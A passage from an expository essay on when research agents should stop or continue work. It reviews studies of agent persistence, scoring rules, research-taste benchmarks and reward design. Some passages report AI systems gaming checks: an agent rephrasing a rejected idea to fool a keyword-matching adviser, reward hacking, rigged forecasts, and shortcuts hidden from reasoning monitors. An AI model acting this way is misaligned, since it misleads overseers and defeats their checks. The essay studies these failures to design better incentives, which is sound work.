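Forks can also show what an agent would have gained by stopping. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents questions that could be answered by combining two facts from a library of ten paragraphs. An agent had eight actions, each a search, a lookup within a page or a final answer. In one condition the search tool was broken throughout and returned only paragraphs from other questions' libraries. In others the tool worked normally, recovered after one to three bad results, or broke from the third result on. An agent therefore couldn't do well in every condition by always giving up quickly or by never giving up.

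After each result, the experimenters copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful. The question and reply stayed out of the original conversation, so they didn't affect what the agent did next. Every model whose judgments they recorded called a broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Four of the five models checked for this also recognised a relevant paragraph at least 77% of the time when they first found it, so most weren't just calling everything useless.

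Yet the agents rarely acted on these judgments. After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. They usually kept searching until they ran out of actions.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether stopping would have been better by returning three small models to the first point where they had judged five results in a row useless and making them answer immediately. They compared these answers with the outcomes of the recorded runs, which had continued past that point.

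| Model | Decision points | Correct when made to answer | Correct in the recorded run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 461 | 17% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 610 | 16% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 544 | 15% | 1% |

The models could have answered some questions from memory but kept searching instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed more correct answers this way. When forced to answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of 284 questions (40%), but when left alone, it answered only one of them. The forced answers came from a separate run on the same questions, so the comparison is slightly less exact than one made by restarting the same run.

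When Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favoured answering, it answered at only 32 of 595 decision points, which suggests that it didn't continue because it expected a benefit. Telling the small models that they had eight actions made them answer more often, but mostly on the last action. When the experimenters doubled the limit, the answers moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Showing the small models a running count of useless results didn't make them stop in response.

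Zhang and colleagues checked whether agents were responding to the evidence or just to the time. They compared decisions made at the same step when every earlier result had seemed useless and when at least one had seemed useful. An agent that responds to accumulating failures should stop more often in the first case. Without help, the four open models instead stopped 2 to 11 percentage points less often in that case.

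The remedy that worked for all the models was to take the decision away from the agent. After five useless judgments in a row, the software removed the search options, so the agent could only answer. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50% to 60%, averaged over the six conditions. Even Claude Sonnet 5, the only model whose unaided stopping partly followed the evidence, improved from 40% to 51% when the tool was broken throughout.

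The rule's success depends on how the experimenters broke the tool. In an extra test where the tool recovered after five bad results, the same rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41% to 20%, because it forced the agent to answer just before searching would have started to work.

This is very different from deciding whether to drop a research project. The agents had at most a few actions left to waste, and a paragraph about the wrong subject is much easier to recognise as useless than a disappointing experiment. Researchers who stop also can't usually recall the answer. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can judge its results correctly and still fail to act on them, but it doesn't measure how often research agents persist too long.

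*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) compares stopping and continuing within a model's written reasoning. When a small model already had the right answer at an early checkpoint, making it continue lowered its accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. But the comparison includes only cases in which the answer was already right, so continuing could not have raised accuracy. The result therefore doesn't establish that stopping is better when it is unclear whether the answer is right.

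### Lines of reasoning that models dropped

A reasoning model can also abandon a promising idea partway through a single answer, which researchers call underthinking. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out long chains of reasoning on hard mathematics and science questions. The models changed approach far more often in wrong answers than in right ones. They may have been dropping good ideas, or they may have had none and kept looking.

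To tell these apart, the team split each wrong answer into separate "thoughts" and had two other models, which were shown the correct answer, judge whether each thought could have led to it. A thought counted as correct if either judge was fully confident in it. Over 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one such thought. The team didn't have the original model continue the dropped thoughts, so the study doesn't show how often that model would have succeeded if it had persisted.

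The judges also made too many mistakes for the 70% to be reliable. In a test on 90 thoughts, they wrongly approved 10 of the 55 incorrect ones, or 18%. If an answer contains six hopeless thoughts and the judges make independent mistakes at that rate, they have a 70% chance of approving at least one. Their mistakes about the same problem probably aren't independent, which would lower this figure, but longer answers give them more chances to make a mistake.

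The same mistakes affect the team's measure of underthinking. For $N$ wrong answers, it is

$$\xi=\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{T_1-C_1}{T_1}+\dots+\frac{T_N-C_N}{T_N}\right),$$

where $T_i$ is the length of answer $i$ and $C_i$ is the length up to the end of its first correct thought. (If there is no correct thought, the answer contributes zero.) In one example, the first correct thought ended after 411 of 7,681 tokens, so the measure treats 95% of the answer as wasted. If the judges wrongly approve an early thought, they make a model that had no good ideas look as if it gave up on one.

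The team got better evidence by making the model less likely to use words that signal a change of approach. Its accuracy improved without retraining, so switching less often helped that model on average, even if some of its switches were sensible. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found more underthinking on harder problems and in wrong answers, but harder problems have more dead ends, so a good reasoner would switch more often on them too.

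*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles and planning tasks in which a program, rather than a model's opinion, can check whether a correct solution is still reachable from the branch the model is leaving. Of the switches that a detector based on words like "alternatively" would count as underthinking, half left a branch from which no correct solution was reachable. Penalising those words would therefore discourage sensible changes of direction as often as premature ones.

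When the model abandoned a branch that could still have worked, it usually reached the answer anyway, by returning or by another route. In the median case it spent 21% of the run's tokens elsewhere, but runs with such a mistake were hardly more likely to end in a wrong answer. The mistake was more serious when the model abandoned a complete, correct solution. Between a sixth and a third of the failed runs had contained such a solution.

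Even here, nobody observed what would have happened if the model had continued. The program shows that a solution exists on the abandoned branch, but the model might not have found it with its remaining tokens. Four expert reviewers confirmed only 32% of the steps that *ARBOR* flagged as underthinking, though they could rarely tell from the text whether a branch could still work. Research projects have no such program, because writing one would require already knowing which approaches can succeed.

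### Continuing some condemned lines at random

Suppose a laboratory decides to drop 100 lines of research, then chooses 20 of them at random and continues them anyway. If 3 of the 20 succeed, about 15 of the 100 would probably have succeeded if all had been continued. Because the laboratory chose the 20 at random, managers' unrecorded reasons for continuing a line can't bias the estimate. The random choice also provides the overlap that weighting methods need.

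The most likely result is harder to interpret. If none of the 20 succeeds, the laboratory hasn't shown that its dropped lines were worthless. When a share $s$ of the dropped lines would succeed, the chance that $n$ of them all fail is $(1-s)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $s$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$s_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Lines continued, all of which fail | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
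|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Whether 14% is low enough depends on what a success is worth. In the original detector example, a success was worth 30 months of work, so another month was worthwhile if it had more than a 3.3% chance of success. To rule out a chance that high, the laboratory would have to continue 89 lines for a month each and see every one fail.

A smaller experiment can still reveal large mistakes. If 20% of the dropped lines would have succeeded, there is only about a 1% chance that 20 chosen at random would all fail. Testing 20 lines is therefore enough to detect that a laboratory is dropping many good ideas, but not to rule out that it is dropping a few. When the true success rate is close to the break-even point, the laboratory may never find out whether it is above or below that point, but it also loses little by choosing wrongly.

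The time allowed for each continued line matters as much as the number of lines. After four failures, the detector has a 3% chance of succeeding in one more month and a 14% chance of succeeding within another year, so a laboratory that allowed only a month would miss most of the lines that would have succeeded within a year. The laboratory should also set the time in advance, or its staff will abandon the lines again after the first setback.

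It can reduce the cost by continuing promising lines more often. For example, it might continue half of the 20 most promising lines and a tenth of the other 80, or 18 in all. Each success in the first group then counts as 2 and each in the second as 10. The estimate for the second group will be very imprecise because it depends on only eight lines.

People may also put less effort into a project that their managers have decided to drop, which would make dropped lines of research look worse than they were. With research agents, an operator can avoid this by giving the work to a copy of the agent that doesn't know about the decision. But a line that needs its original researcher's enthusiasm or experience may do worse with any replacement.

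### Letting a coin decide

In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) found thousands of people willing to leave an important decision to chance. In 2013 he set up a website for people struggling with decisions such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship or go on a diet. The site tossed a virtual coin to show whether they should make the change. Levitt analysed 22,511 tosses and surveyed people two and six months later.

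Many people ignored the coin, but those told to change were still about 25 percentage points more likely to have done so after two months. The coin had only about a third as much influence on important decisions as on less important ones. Levitt couldn't simply compare people who changed with people who didn't, because the two groups might have differed in other ways. He instead used the comparison that chance had created:

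$$\text{effect of changing}=\frac{\bar H_{\text{change}}-\bar H_{\text{stay}}}{\bar A_{\text{change}}-\bar A_{\text{stay}}}.$$

Here $\bar H$ is the average happiness of the group whose coin toss came up "change" or "stay", and $\bar A$ is the share of that group who changed.

A laboratory whose managers sometimes overrule the coin can use the same calculation. Suppose coin tosses assign 50 of 100 doubtful lines to be continued and 50 to be stopped. Managers continue 30 of the first group, of which 6 succeed, and 10 of the second, of which 2 succeed. The first group has 20 more continued lines and 4 more successes, so about 20% of the lines continued because of the coin succeeded. This estimate doesn't cover lines that managers would have continued or stopped regardless of the toss, but managers most need help with the doubtful ones.

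For important decisions, people who changed because of the coin were much happier six months later, although the difference at two months wasn't statistically significant. Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about major changes. The version published in 2021 also reports that those told to change were more satisfied with their decisions.

The participants were volunteers, many of them fans of Levitt's popular work, and they reported their own happiness. Levitt received only 8,159 completed surveys at six months. People who followed the coin toss were also somewhat more likely to respond. Among those whose friends reported that they had followed it, 86% completed the two-month survey themselves, compared with 80% of those whose friends reported that they hadn't. These results don't show whether researchers in particular give up too late.

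Levitt's design accounts for what people do after they quit, which most studies of abandoned research ignore. He measured how happy people were rather than how the old job turned out, so the result includes whatever they did instead. A laboratory could likewise compare everything researchers produce after being told to continue with everything they produce after being told to stop. That would show whether continuing was better than the alternative, even if the abandoned line would have succeeded.

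### Scoring rules on complete records

A laboratory that finishes all its work can find out exactly what it would have missed by stopping some of it early. Developers of machine-learning models can do this with training curves, which record a model's loss as training proceeds. They train every version to the end, then apply different stopping rules to the curves.

In this invented example, a developer has trained four versions of a model and wants to know when to drop the worse half. Lower losses are better.

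| Version | Loss after 10% of training | Loss after 50% | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.90 | 3.50 | 3.40 |
| B | 4.00 | 3.42 | 3.32 |
| C | 4.20 | 3.60 | 3.45 |
| D | 4.40 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

Keeping only the best two after 10% of training would save 45% of the computation but drop D, which turned out best. Waiting until halfway would save only 25% but keep D. The developer knows this without statistical assumptions because D finished training.

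The score is exact only for these four versions, so the developer needs many more versions to predict how a rule will do on the next batch. They also have to pay for the full runs that the rule is supposed to avoid. An archive of runs that people chose to finish can't replace those full runs, because it omits the ones people dropped after a slow start. Prime Intellect's training-speed runs have this gap, since the company usually continued only the most promising run of each model.

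Training curves can also mislead because developers often reduce the size of a model's updates gradually over the planned length of training. A long run will therefore often have a worse loss at its halfway point than a run planned to be half as long has at its end. Developers can learn from the long run's curve what they would have had if they had stopped it early, but not what a shorter planned run would have achieved.

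Medical researchers have scored rules for stopping trials in a similar way. In *Stopping clinical trials early for futility*, Jitlal, Khan and colleagues (2011) went back to ten completed cancer trials and calculated conditional power, the measure used in the aducanumab trials, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the patients or events. They calculated it once assuming that the remaining patients would respond as the trial's designers had hoped, and once assuming that they would respond like the earlier patients. Because every trial had continued to its target size, the team could compare each early calculation with the final result. But the sample therefore excluded trials that had been stopped early, which may have included the least promising.

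Sully, Julious and Nicholl (2014), in *An investigation of the impact of futility analysis in publicly funded trials*, used outcome data from 33 British trials to simulate a single futility check at some point between 50% and 90% of recruitment. Simulation lets researchers include more trials, but a simulated early result can differ from the one a committee would have seen.

### Narrow misses and rivals

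Sometimes an administrative rule separates similar projects almost at random. Suppose a funder ranks proposals and pays for those above a cutoff. If 15 of the 50 proposals just above it succeed, about 15 of the 50 just below it would probably have succeeded with the same grant. This success rate is a poor guide to proposals far below the cutoff, which were probably weaker.

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, used such a cutoff to study junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health between 1990 and 2005. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. Applicants who narrowly missed a grant were similar beforehand to those who narrowly won one, on every characteristic the study measured. The narrow losers and narrow winners who stayed active then published about the same number of papers. But over the next five years, 16.1%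 of the narrow losers' papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers.

Losing also added about 12.6 percentage points to the chance that a scientist would disappear permanently from the agency's grant system over the next ten years. If the weaker scientists left, the rest would look better even if they had learned nothing from the setback. To check this, Wang, Jones and Wang removed winners with few highly cited papers until the same share of each group remained. The losers still did better, so the departures probably don't explain the whole difference.

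This evidence is about people who lose a grant, not the projects they proposed. Rejected applicants might have found other money for the same project, changed it or dropped it, so their later success doesn't show whether the agency rejected good projects or bad ones. To find out, a researcher would have to follow the proposals and record who carried them out, with how much money and what result.

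Rivals' results are the weakest evidence, because rivals choose which ideas to continue. They also have their own budgets and staff, and may use a different method, as the companies that succeeded with GLP-1 drugs did. Suppose rivals pick up 10 of the 100 lines that a laboratory dropped, and 3 succeed. Even if the laboratory would have done as well on those 10, anywhere from 3 to 93 of the 100 lines could have succeeded if nothing is known about the other 90. The rivals probably picked the most promising lines, so applying their 30% success rate to all 100 is more likely to overestimate the number than to underestimate it.

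## Scoring and rewarding decisions to stop or continue

Finding out what an abandoned line of research would have produced takes extra work, so a laboratory can do this for only a few decisions. Comparing or training research agents requires scores for hundreds or thousands of decisions, so the laboratory has to score a proxy for the missing outcome.

| What the grader scores | What counts as correct | What the score misses |
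|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of success | The result, once somebody has it | Lines that nobody continues |
| Decisions in prepared cases | An answer the examiner already has | Cases in which nobody knows the answer |
| Agreement with experts | The experts' choice | Mistakes that the experts share |
| Predictions of citations or publication | The published record | Work that nobody published |

### Scoring forecasts

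Even a good rule for stopping will drop some lines that would have worked, so one result can't show whether a forecast of 15% was any good. The results of a hundred such forecasts can. A scoring rule turns each forecast and result into a number. The best-known is the Brier score,

$$(f-y)^2,$$

where $f$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

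Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is $r$ but reports $f$. The score they should expect is

$$r(1-f)^2+(1-r)f^2=(f-r)^2+r(1-r).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the forecaster does best by reporting exactly $r$. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Scoring the plain distance between $f$ and $y$ isn't proper, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 15% expects a better score for reporting 0% (0.15) than for reporting 15% (0.255). A laboratory that used this rule would reward its staff for giving every doubtful line of research no chance of success.

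The agents in Kanke's study forecast whether each of their experiments would pass a threshold. Nearly every forecast got a score because the study attempted every experiment. The average Brier score was 0.192, better than the 0.240 from always forecasting the pass rate on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, which had read only the original paper and short descriptions of the experiments, did about as well, so the agents don't seem to have learned much about how an experiment would turn out by designing it.

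The agents chose their own thresholds, which makes their scores hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra set strict ones, and only 20% of its experiments passed. A constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.16 on those experiments, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.12. Claude Fable 5.1's experiments passed 55% of the time, so a constant forecast of 55% would have scored 0.25, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.22. Most of the gap between the two models' scores therefore comes from the thresholds. An agent could also improve its score by proposing experiments that can hardly fail.

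Passing a threshold is also different from succeeding, because passing depends partly on where the threshold was set. In one case, four agents tested the same idea, and reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three agents had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed.

### When the forecaster also decides

Scoring rules work less well when the forecast affects which lines of research continue. Suppose an agent believes that proposal A has a 50% chance of success and proposal B a 10% chance. The laboratory runs whichever has the higher forecast and scores only that one. If the agent is honest, the laboratory runs A, and the agent expects a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), because events with a 50% chance are the hardest to predict. If the agent says that A has only a 5% chance, the laboratory runs B, and the agent expects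 a better score of 0.09, even though B is the worse proposal.

If stopped lines get no score, an agent that makes the decision itself can protect its forecasting record even more easily, by continuing only the few lines whose results it can predict and abandoning the uncertain ones. That record will look excellent, even though the agent has dropped the lines from which the laboratory had most to learn.

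Economists and computer scientists met this problem in decision markets, an idea of the economist Robin Hanson. People in such a market bet on what would happen under each possible decision, and the organiser cancels the bets on decisions that nobody takes. In *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011), Yiling Chen, Ian Kash, Mike Ruberry and Victor Shnayder showed how to restore honest incentives. The organiser has to give every option some chance of being chosen, then divide the score by that chance. If the laboratory takes option $a$ with probability $\pi_a$, the agent's score is

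$$\frac{(f_a-y_a)^2}{\pi_a}.$$

An option with a 10% chance of being chosen is scored only a tenth of the time, but its score is multiplied by ten. On average, the agent's total is therefore the sum of its Brier scores on all the options, whichever one the laboratory favours, so the agent no longer gains by steering the choice.

In the example, suppose the laboratory runs the proposal with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time.

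| Agent's forecasts for A and B | Expected score if the higher forecast always decides | Expected score with random choice and reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 5% and 10% (understating A) | 0.09 | 0.54 |

The agent now scores better by forecasting honestly. To achieve this, the laboratory has to run B a tenth of the time, which lowers its chance of success from 50% to 46%. If it ran B only 1% of the time, each result from B would count a hundred times over, and luck would affect the score far more than skill unless the agent made a great many forecasts. The same method works for a single line of research that the laboratory may continue or stop, and it uses the randomised continuation that a laboratory might want anyway.

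The laboratory also needs to keep the forecaster from doing the work, because an agent that has forecast failure can make its forecast come true by doing the work badly. Kanke's design avoids most of this problem because a separate system carried out the experiments and didn't see the forecasts.

A laboratory that wants only a recommendation could reward the agent according to how the chosen proposal turns out. The agent would then have a reason to recommend A, but no reason to report B's chances accurately.

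### Prepared cases with a known answer

An examiner who writes the case can score the decision without waiting for results. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) built 82 short research tasks, one of which tests what they call the "courage to quit". The agent gets the logs of five failed attempts to improve a text classifier by changing its learning rate and dropout (a setting that randomly switches off parts of the network during training). The training curves have levelled off. The agent has to summarise the runs and say, with evidence from the logs, whether the team should continue or pivot. To pass, it must recommend stopping.

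The instructions include the question of whether it is time to stop, which is a large hint. An agent in the middle of its own project has to think of that question without being prompted. The expected answer also rests on the designers' judgment, since they don't report a sixth round of tuning.

Wang and colleagues report no separate result for this task, only scores for its category, which covers independent judgment and also includes refusing to falsify data. The 16 combinations of model and software they tested scored between 46.2% and 76.9%. Those percentages imply 13 tasks, so the worst combination passed 6 and the best passed 10. The best combination could therefore have failed the one task about stopping.

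An agent that always quits would get full marks on a test made only of dead ends, so examiners also need cases where the agent should continue. In another task in the set, a method that combines photographs with radar images scored 41.2, well below the baseline's 55.8. The notes suggest that the method may not help, but the radar part of the network was producing almost no signal. The agent has to find the faults in the data processing and the model instead of concluding that the method doesn't work.

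Automatic grading can also misjudge an agent's decision. In one task, a supervisor orders the agent to change a measured result. Kimi K2.6 left the data alone and called the request scientific misconduct, but the grading program failed it because its reply contained none of the phrases the program searched for, such as "cannot" or "refuse". Such a program could also pass an agent that wrote "stop" for no good reason.

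Another task tests whether agents keep proposing ideas that a simulated adviser has already rejected. An agent fails if two of its proposals fall into the same category. One agent that passed had first proposed a variant of LoRA, a fine-tuning method, and the adviser rejected it. The agent noticed that the adviser was matching keywords, proposed the same variant without the word "LoRA", and got credit for a new idea. The task also counts any return to a rejected category as a mistake, but the strongest agents in Prime Intellect's runs set records partly by retesting failed ideas.

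An examiner could get a more reliable answer key by generating the problem. A program that generates a line of research like the detector, with known odds, effort and rewards, can calculate that the agent should stop after four failures and grade each agent by the expected loss from its choice. Stopping one failure early loses an expected 0.07 months of work, and continuing until the twelfth failure loses about 3 months. This method grades the decision regardless of luck, but it only tests whether an agent can use known odds, and estimating the odds is usually the harder part of real research.

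### Agreement with experts

When nobody knows the answer, a grader can ask experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI models choose one proposal from each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026 and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two scored near chance and one scored below it.

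With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 attempts out of 20. So the best model's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't mean a model is worse than guessing. The results do suggest that models that excel at mathematics and coding haven't also learned this kind of judgment.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) comes closer to testing a decision about what to do next. Trehan and Chopra showed eight models the goal and results of a recent machine-learning paper, along with two possible next steps, one recommended by the paper's authors and one taken from a similar paper. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same option twice. The models chose the authors' recommendation both times on 45.0%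 to 67.5% of the 80 pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. They chose the other option both times on 15.0% to 36.2%.

Always picking the option worded more like the project description would have matched the authors' choices 80% of the time, more often than any of the models did. A high score on this test therefore needn't reflect good judgment. Consistent disagreement with the authors isn't necessarily an error either, and Trehan and Chopra don't treat it as one. The authors may have recommended a direction that they never pursued or that later failed.

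Agreement with experts is most useful for catching decisions that nearly every expert would reject, such as dropping a method because of a crash. It is least useful when a whole field has wrongly given up on finding something, as happened with faster algorithms for 3SUM.

### Learning taste from citations and journals

Expert labels are expensive, so some developers train models on existing records. The judge in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* was trained on 720,341 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Its most accurate version picked the more-cited paper in 82.7% of test pairs, and in 83.1% of pairs published after its training data ended. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations build up over years and depend on the authors' networks and the journal's prestige.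 They trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published an article, given only its research question and theory. The best model for each field was correct 55.0% to 85.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In management, the best model scored 59.2%, and a majority vote of journal editors and board members scored 41.6%.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) based its labels on which of two methods did better on a public benchmark, a more objective measure. The small trained model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

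These are real predictive abilities, but journal tiers and benchmark scores, like citations, exist only for work that somebody finished and released. *AutoResearch* (2026) illustrates how many ideas this can leave out. The system it describes, which shares its name with Karpathy's project, generated about 2,584 ideas in one week. About 355 entered the queue for experiments, roughly 22 were tested, and about 14 held up. A model trained on that week's results would have outcomes for fewer than 1% of the ideas.

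A trained judge may still help with part of the decision. Citation counts partly reflect how much other researchers value a finding, so they are evidence about $R$, the value of success. They give almost no evidence about $p$, the chance that an unfinished line will work, because the papers in each pair already had results worth publishing. Citations also undervalue work whose importance takes decades to show, as *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* acknowledges. For example, a judge trained on them in 1990 might have rated GLP-1 no higher than Pfizer did.

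Selection can also make a model learn the opposite of the truth, as in the example of the famous collaborators. If journals accept papers on unfashionable topics only when the results are unusually strong, a model could wrongly learn that such topics produce stronger results. To avoid this, it would need outcomes for ordinary attempts, including failures, so datasets like Kanke's 415 experiments are more useful here than their size suggests.

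### How rewards move the stopping point

A score used in training becomes a reward, and the agent will learn whatever behaviour earns it. In the original detector example, the line has a 30% chance of being workable and, if it is, a 20% chance of success each month. A success is worth 30 months of work to the laboratory, and each attempt uses one month. The agent in this example acts only to maximise its reward and has at most twelve months.

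| Reward | When the agent gives up | Laboratory's average net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 for success | After 12 failures, when time runs out | −1.4 |
| 30 for success, minus 1 a month | After 4 failures | 1.63 |
| 30 for success, minus 1.5 a month | After 2 failures | 1.30 |
| 30 for success, minus 1 a month, plus 5 for an honest negative result | After 3 failures | 1.56 |
| 30 for success, minus 1 a month, plus 15 for an honest negative result | Before starting, if the grader allows it | 0 |

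With a reward only for success, another attempt costs the agent nothing, so it never has a reason to stop. Charging it the true cost of each month gives the right stopping point, and charging too much makes it quit early. A bonus for negative results also makes it quit earlier, because an agent that succeeds loses the bonus. With a bonus of $b$, another month is worthwhile only if

$$pq(30-b)>1.$$

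The bonus may still be worth having. The table assumes that graders never accept a false claim of success. If they sometimes do, an agent with no result can gain by inventing one. With a bonus of 5, an honest negative report has a higher expected reward as long as graders accept fewer than one false claim in six. In this example, the laboratory gives up only 0.07 months of work per project to remove the incentive to invent a result.

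An agent can game each part of the reward. To earn the reward for success, it can replace the goal with an easier one or keep trying random seeds until a test passes. Mule and colleagues saw consistent reward hacking when they first trained a model with reinforcement learning and rewarded it only for correct predictions. If each step is penalized, the agent can combine several experiments into one step or skip a control experiment that would have exposed a bug.

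A bonus for negative results gives an agent a reason to start projects it knows will fail. Suppose the laboratory pays the bonus of 5 only after four fair attempts. The agent loses 4 from four failures, so it gains 1 from every hopeless line it starts. Requiring the report to pass a checklist for negative results would catch careless tests, but not careful tests of a worthless idea. The laboratory could instead pay the bonus only for lines that independent forecasters had thought promising.

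*SelfAI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a score of this general kind to evaluate a system that searches for good experimental settings. The score rewards improvement and penalizes finding the best settings late or continuing to search long after finding them. On one task, predicting house prices, nearly all the search methods reached about the same final accuracy, so their scores differed mostly because of how long they searched. But the score for a decision to continue depends on what the later trials happen to find. If an agent runs 20 more trials and none improves on its best result, all 20 count against it, but the same decision scores much better if the twentieth finds a new best. An agent trained on that score could learn to stop at the first decent result whenever the penalty outweighs the likely improvement, regardless of whether another trial would be worthwhile for the laboratory.

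### Tolerating early failure

In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso showed that the best contract for encouraging people to explore new methods tolerates early failure, and may even reward it, while paying well for later success. Paying for success at every stage encourages people to stick with methods they know, because new methods will probably fail at first.

Suppose a scientist works for two periods. The standard method succeeds half the time. There is a 35% chance that a new method always works and a 65% chance that it always fails. A scientist who tries the new method first, and returns to the standard one if it fails, averages 1.025 successes over the two periods, compared with 1 for using the standard method throughout. Now suppose the funder drops anyone who fails in the first period. Trying the new method first then averages 0.70 successes, compared with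 0.75 for the standard method, so the scientist will choose the standard method. If the funder instead keeps the scientist for both periods but pays only for success in the second, trying the new method first is clearly better, averaging 0.675 successes in that period compared with 0.5.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso looked for this effect in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. Scientists who lose the funding get a couple of years to wind down. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) are usually shorter, pay for a project described in advance, and are hard to renew after a failure. The study compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won similar early-career prizes and were mostly funded by the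 NIH.

After adjusting for earlier differences between the groups, the study estimated that a Howard Hughes appointment raised scientists' output of papers by 39% and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The appointed scientists also produced about a third more flops, papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment. We would expect both hits and flops to increase if the scientists took more risks.

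But the Howard Hughes Medical Institute picks scientists it expects to do well, and its committees may have seen promise that the study couldn't measure. The appointments also bring prestige, generous money and freedom to change projects, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure. It also doesn't show whether the scientists dropped the right lines of research, though they may have abandoned bad ideas faster because nobody held them to a plan.

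In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), Florian Ederer and Manso report cleaner evidence from a laboratory experiment on a much smaller problem. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds and could either adjust a familiar strategy or look for a better location. The experimenters randomly assigned each participant to one of three pay schemes. By the last round, about 80% of those paid only for profits in the second half had found the best location, compared with about 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those who received a share of profits throughout.

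Prime Intellect acted rather like the strict funder when it stopped all but each model's most promising run after about a day. Waiting longer would be fairer to bold approaches, but each extra day uses computing time, and most bold approaches will still fail.

### Grading the reasons an agent gives

If a supervisor penalises bad reasons in an agent's written reasoning, such as "I have already spent three days on this", the agent may stop writing them down but still act on them. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

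The same thing could easily happen with sunk costs. An agent penalised for mentioning past spending might stop mentioning it but still let it influence the decision, and the supervisor would lose the clearest sign of the error.

Written reasons may not reliably show how a judgment was made. Mule and colleagues' model was right 77.1% of the time when it gave only an answer, but 71.35% of the time when they trained it to reason first. Gong and colleagues also found that, in management, training models to reason before answering worked less well than training them on the answers alone. In both studies, accurate judgment didn't depend on a written explanation that a grader could have checked.

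A supervisor can test for the sunk-cost error without reading the agent's reasoning. They can give two copies of an agent the same results, remaining budget and options, but tell one that the project has used three days and the other that it has used three hours. If the copies told "three days" continue more often over many trials, and the extra time is not evidence about the project's prospects, then the time already spent is affecting the decision. Experiments on people use the same logic. Rewarding consistent choices also gives the agent much less reason to hide its reasoning than grading the reasoning would.

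### Attempts to make agents decide better

Several developers have tried to correct agents' stopping decisions through the software around the model. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, did this for an agent improving a model of how much land wildfires burn worldwide. They first added a paragraph to the prompt, but the agent still stopped after one shallow pass. They then added a separate program that watches the agent. When the agent signals that it has finished, the program sends a summary of the evidence to another copy of the same language model, which judges whether the search has met its requirements. If it hasn't, the program reopens the run.

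Srinivasan and Paragiri describe two runs in which the loop prevented the agent from stopping. In one, it forced the agent to try new combinations, and the agent kept the model it had started with. In the other, it rejected a stop because the agent's best candidate differed from the baseline by no more than noise. Reopening a run reveals some of what the agent would have missed by stopping, and in the first case the extra search found no improvement. They leave it to future work to measure how often the loop changes the result. One of their strongest candidates came from a run without the loop. Both interventions also made the agent search longer, so they aren't evidence that the loop can end a hopeless search.

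The loop chose between results more convincingly. Two candidates had overall scores of 0.6774 and 0.6767, a meaningless difference. But the higher-scoring one lowered the model's score for northern forests by 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the other, and the loop rejected it. An agent that uses only the overall score to decide when to stop could stop on a result that has made an important part of the model worse.

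In *AutoResearch*, a reviewer with no memory of the earlier work checks the evidence, and the system can then continue, revise, scale up or stop. The paper tests these decisions on three practice competitions from Kaggle.

| Task | Start | Best result | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who survived the Titanic (accuracy) | 0.822 | 0.843 | 0.830 | Scale up |
| Predicting house prices (error, lower is better) | 0.2008 | 0.1251 | 0.120 | Revise |
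| Recognising tweets about disasters (F1, a measure of accuracy) | 0.763 | 0.805 | 0.835 | Stop |

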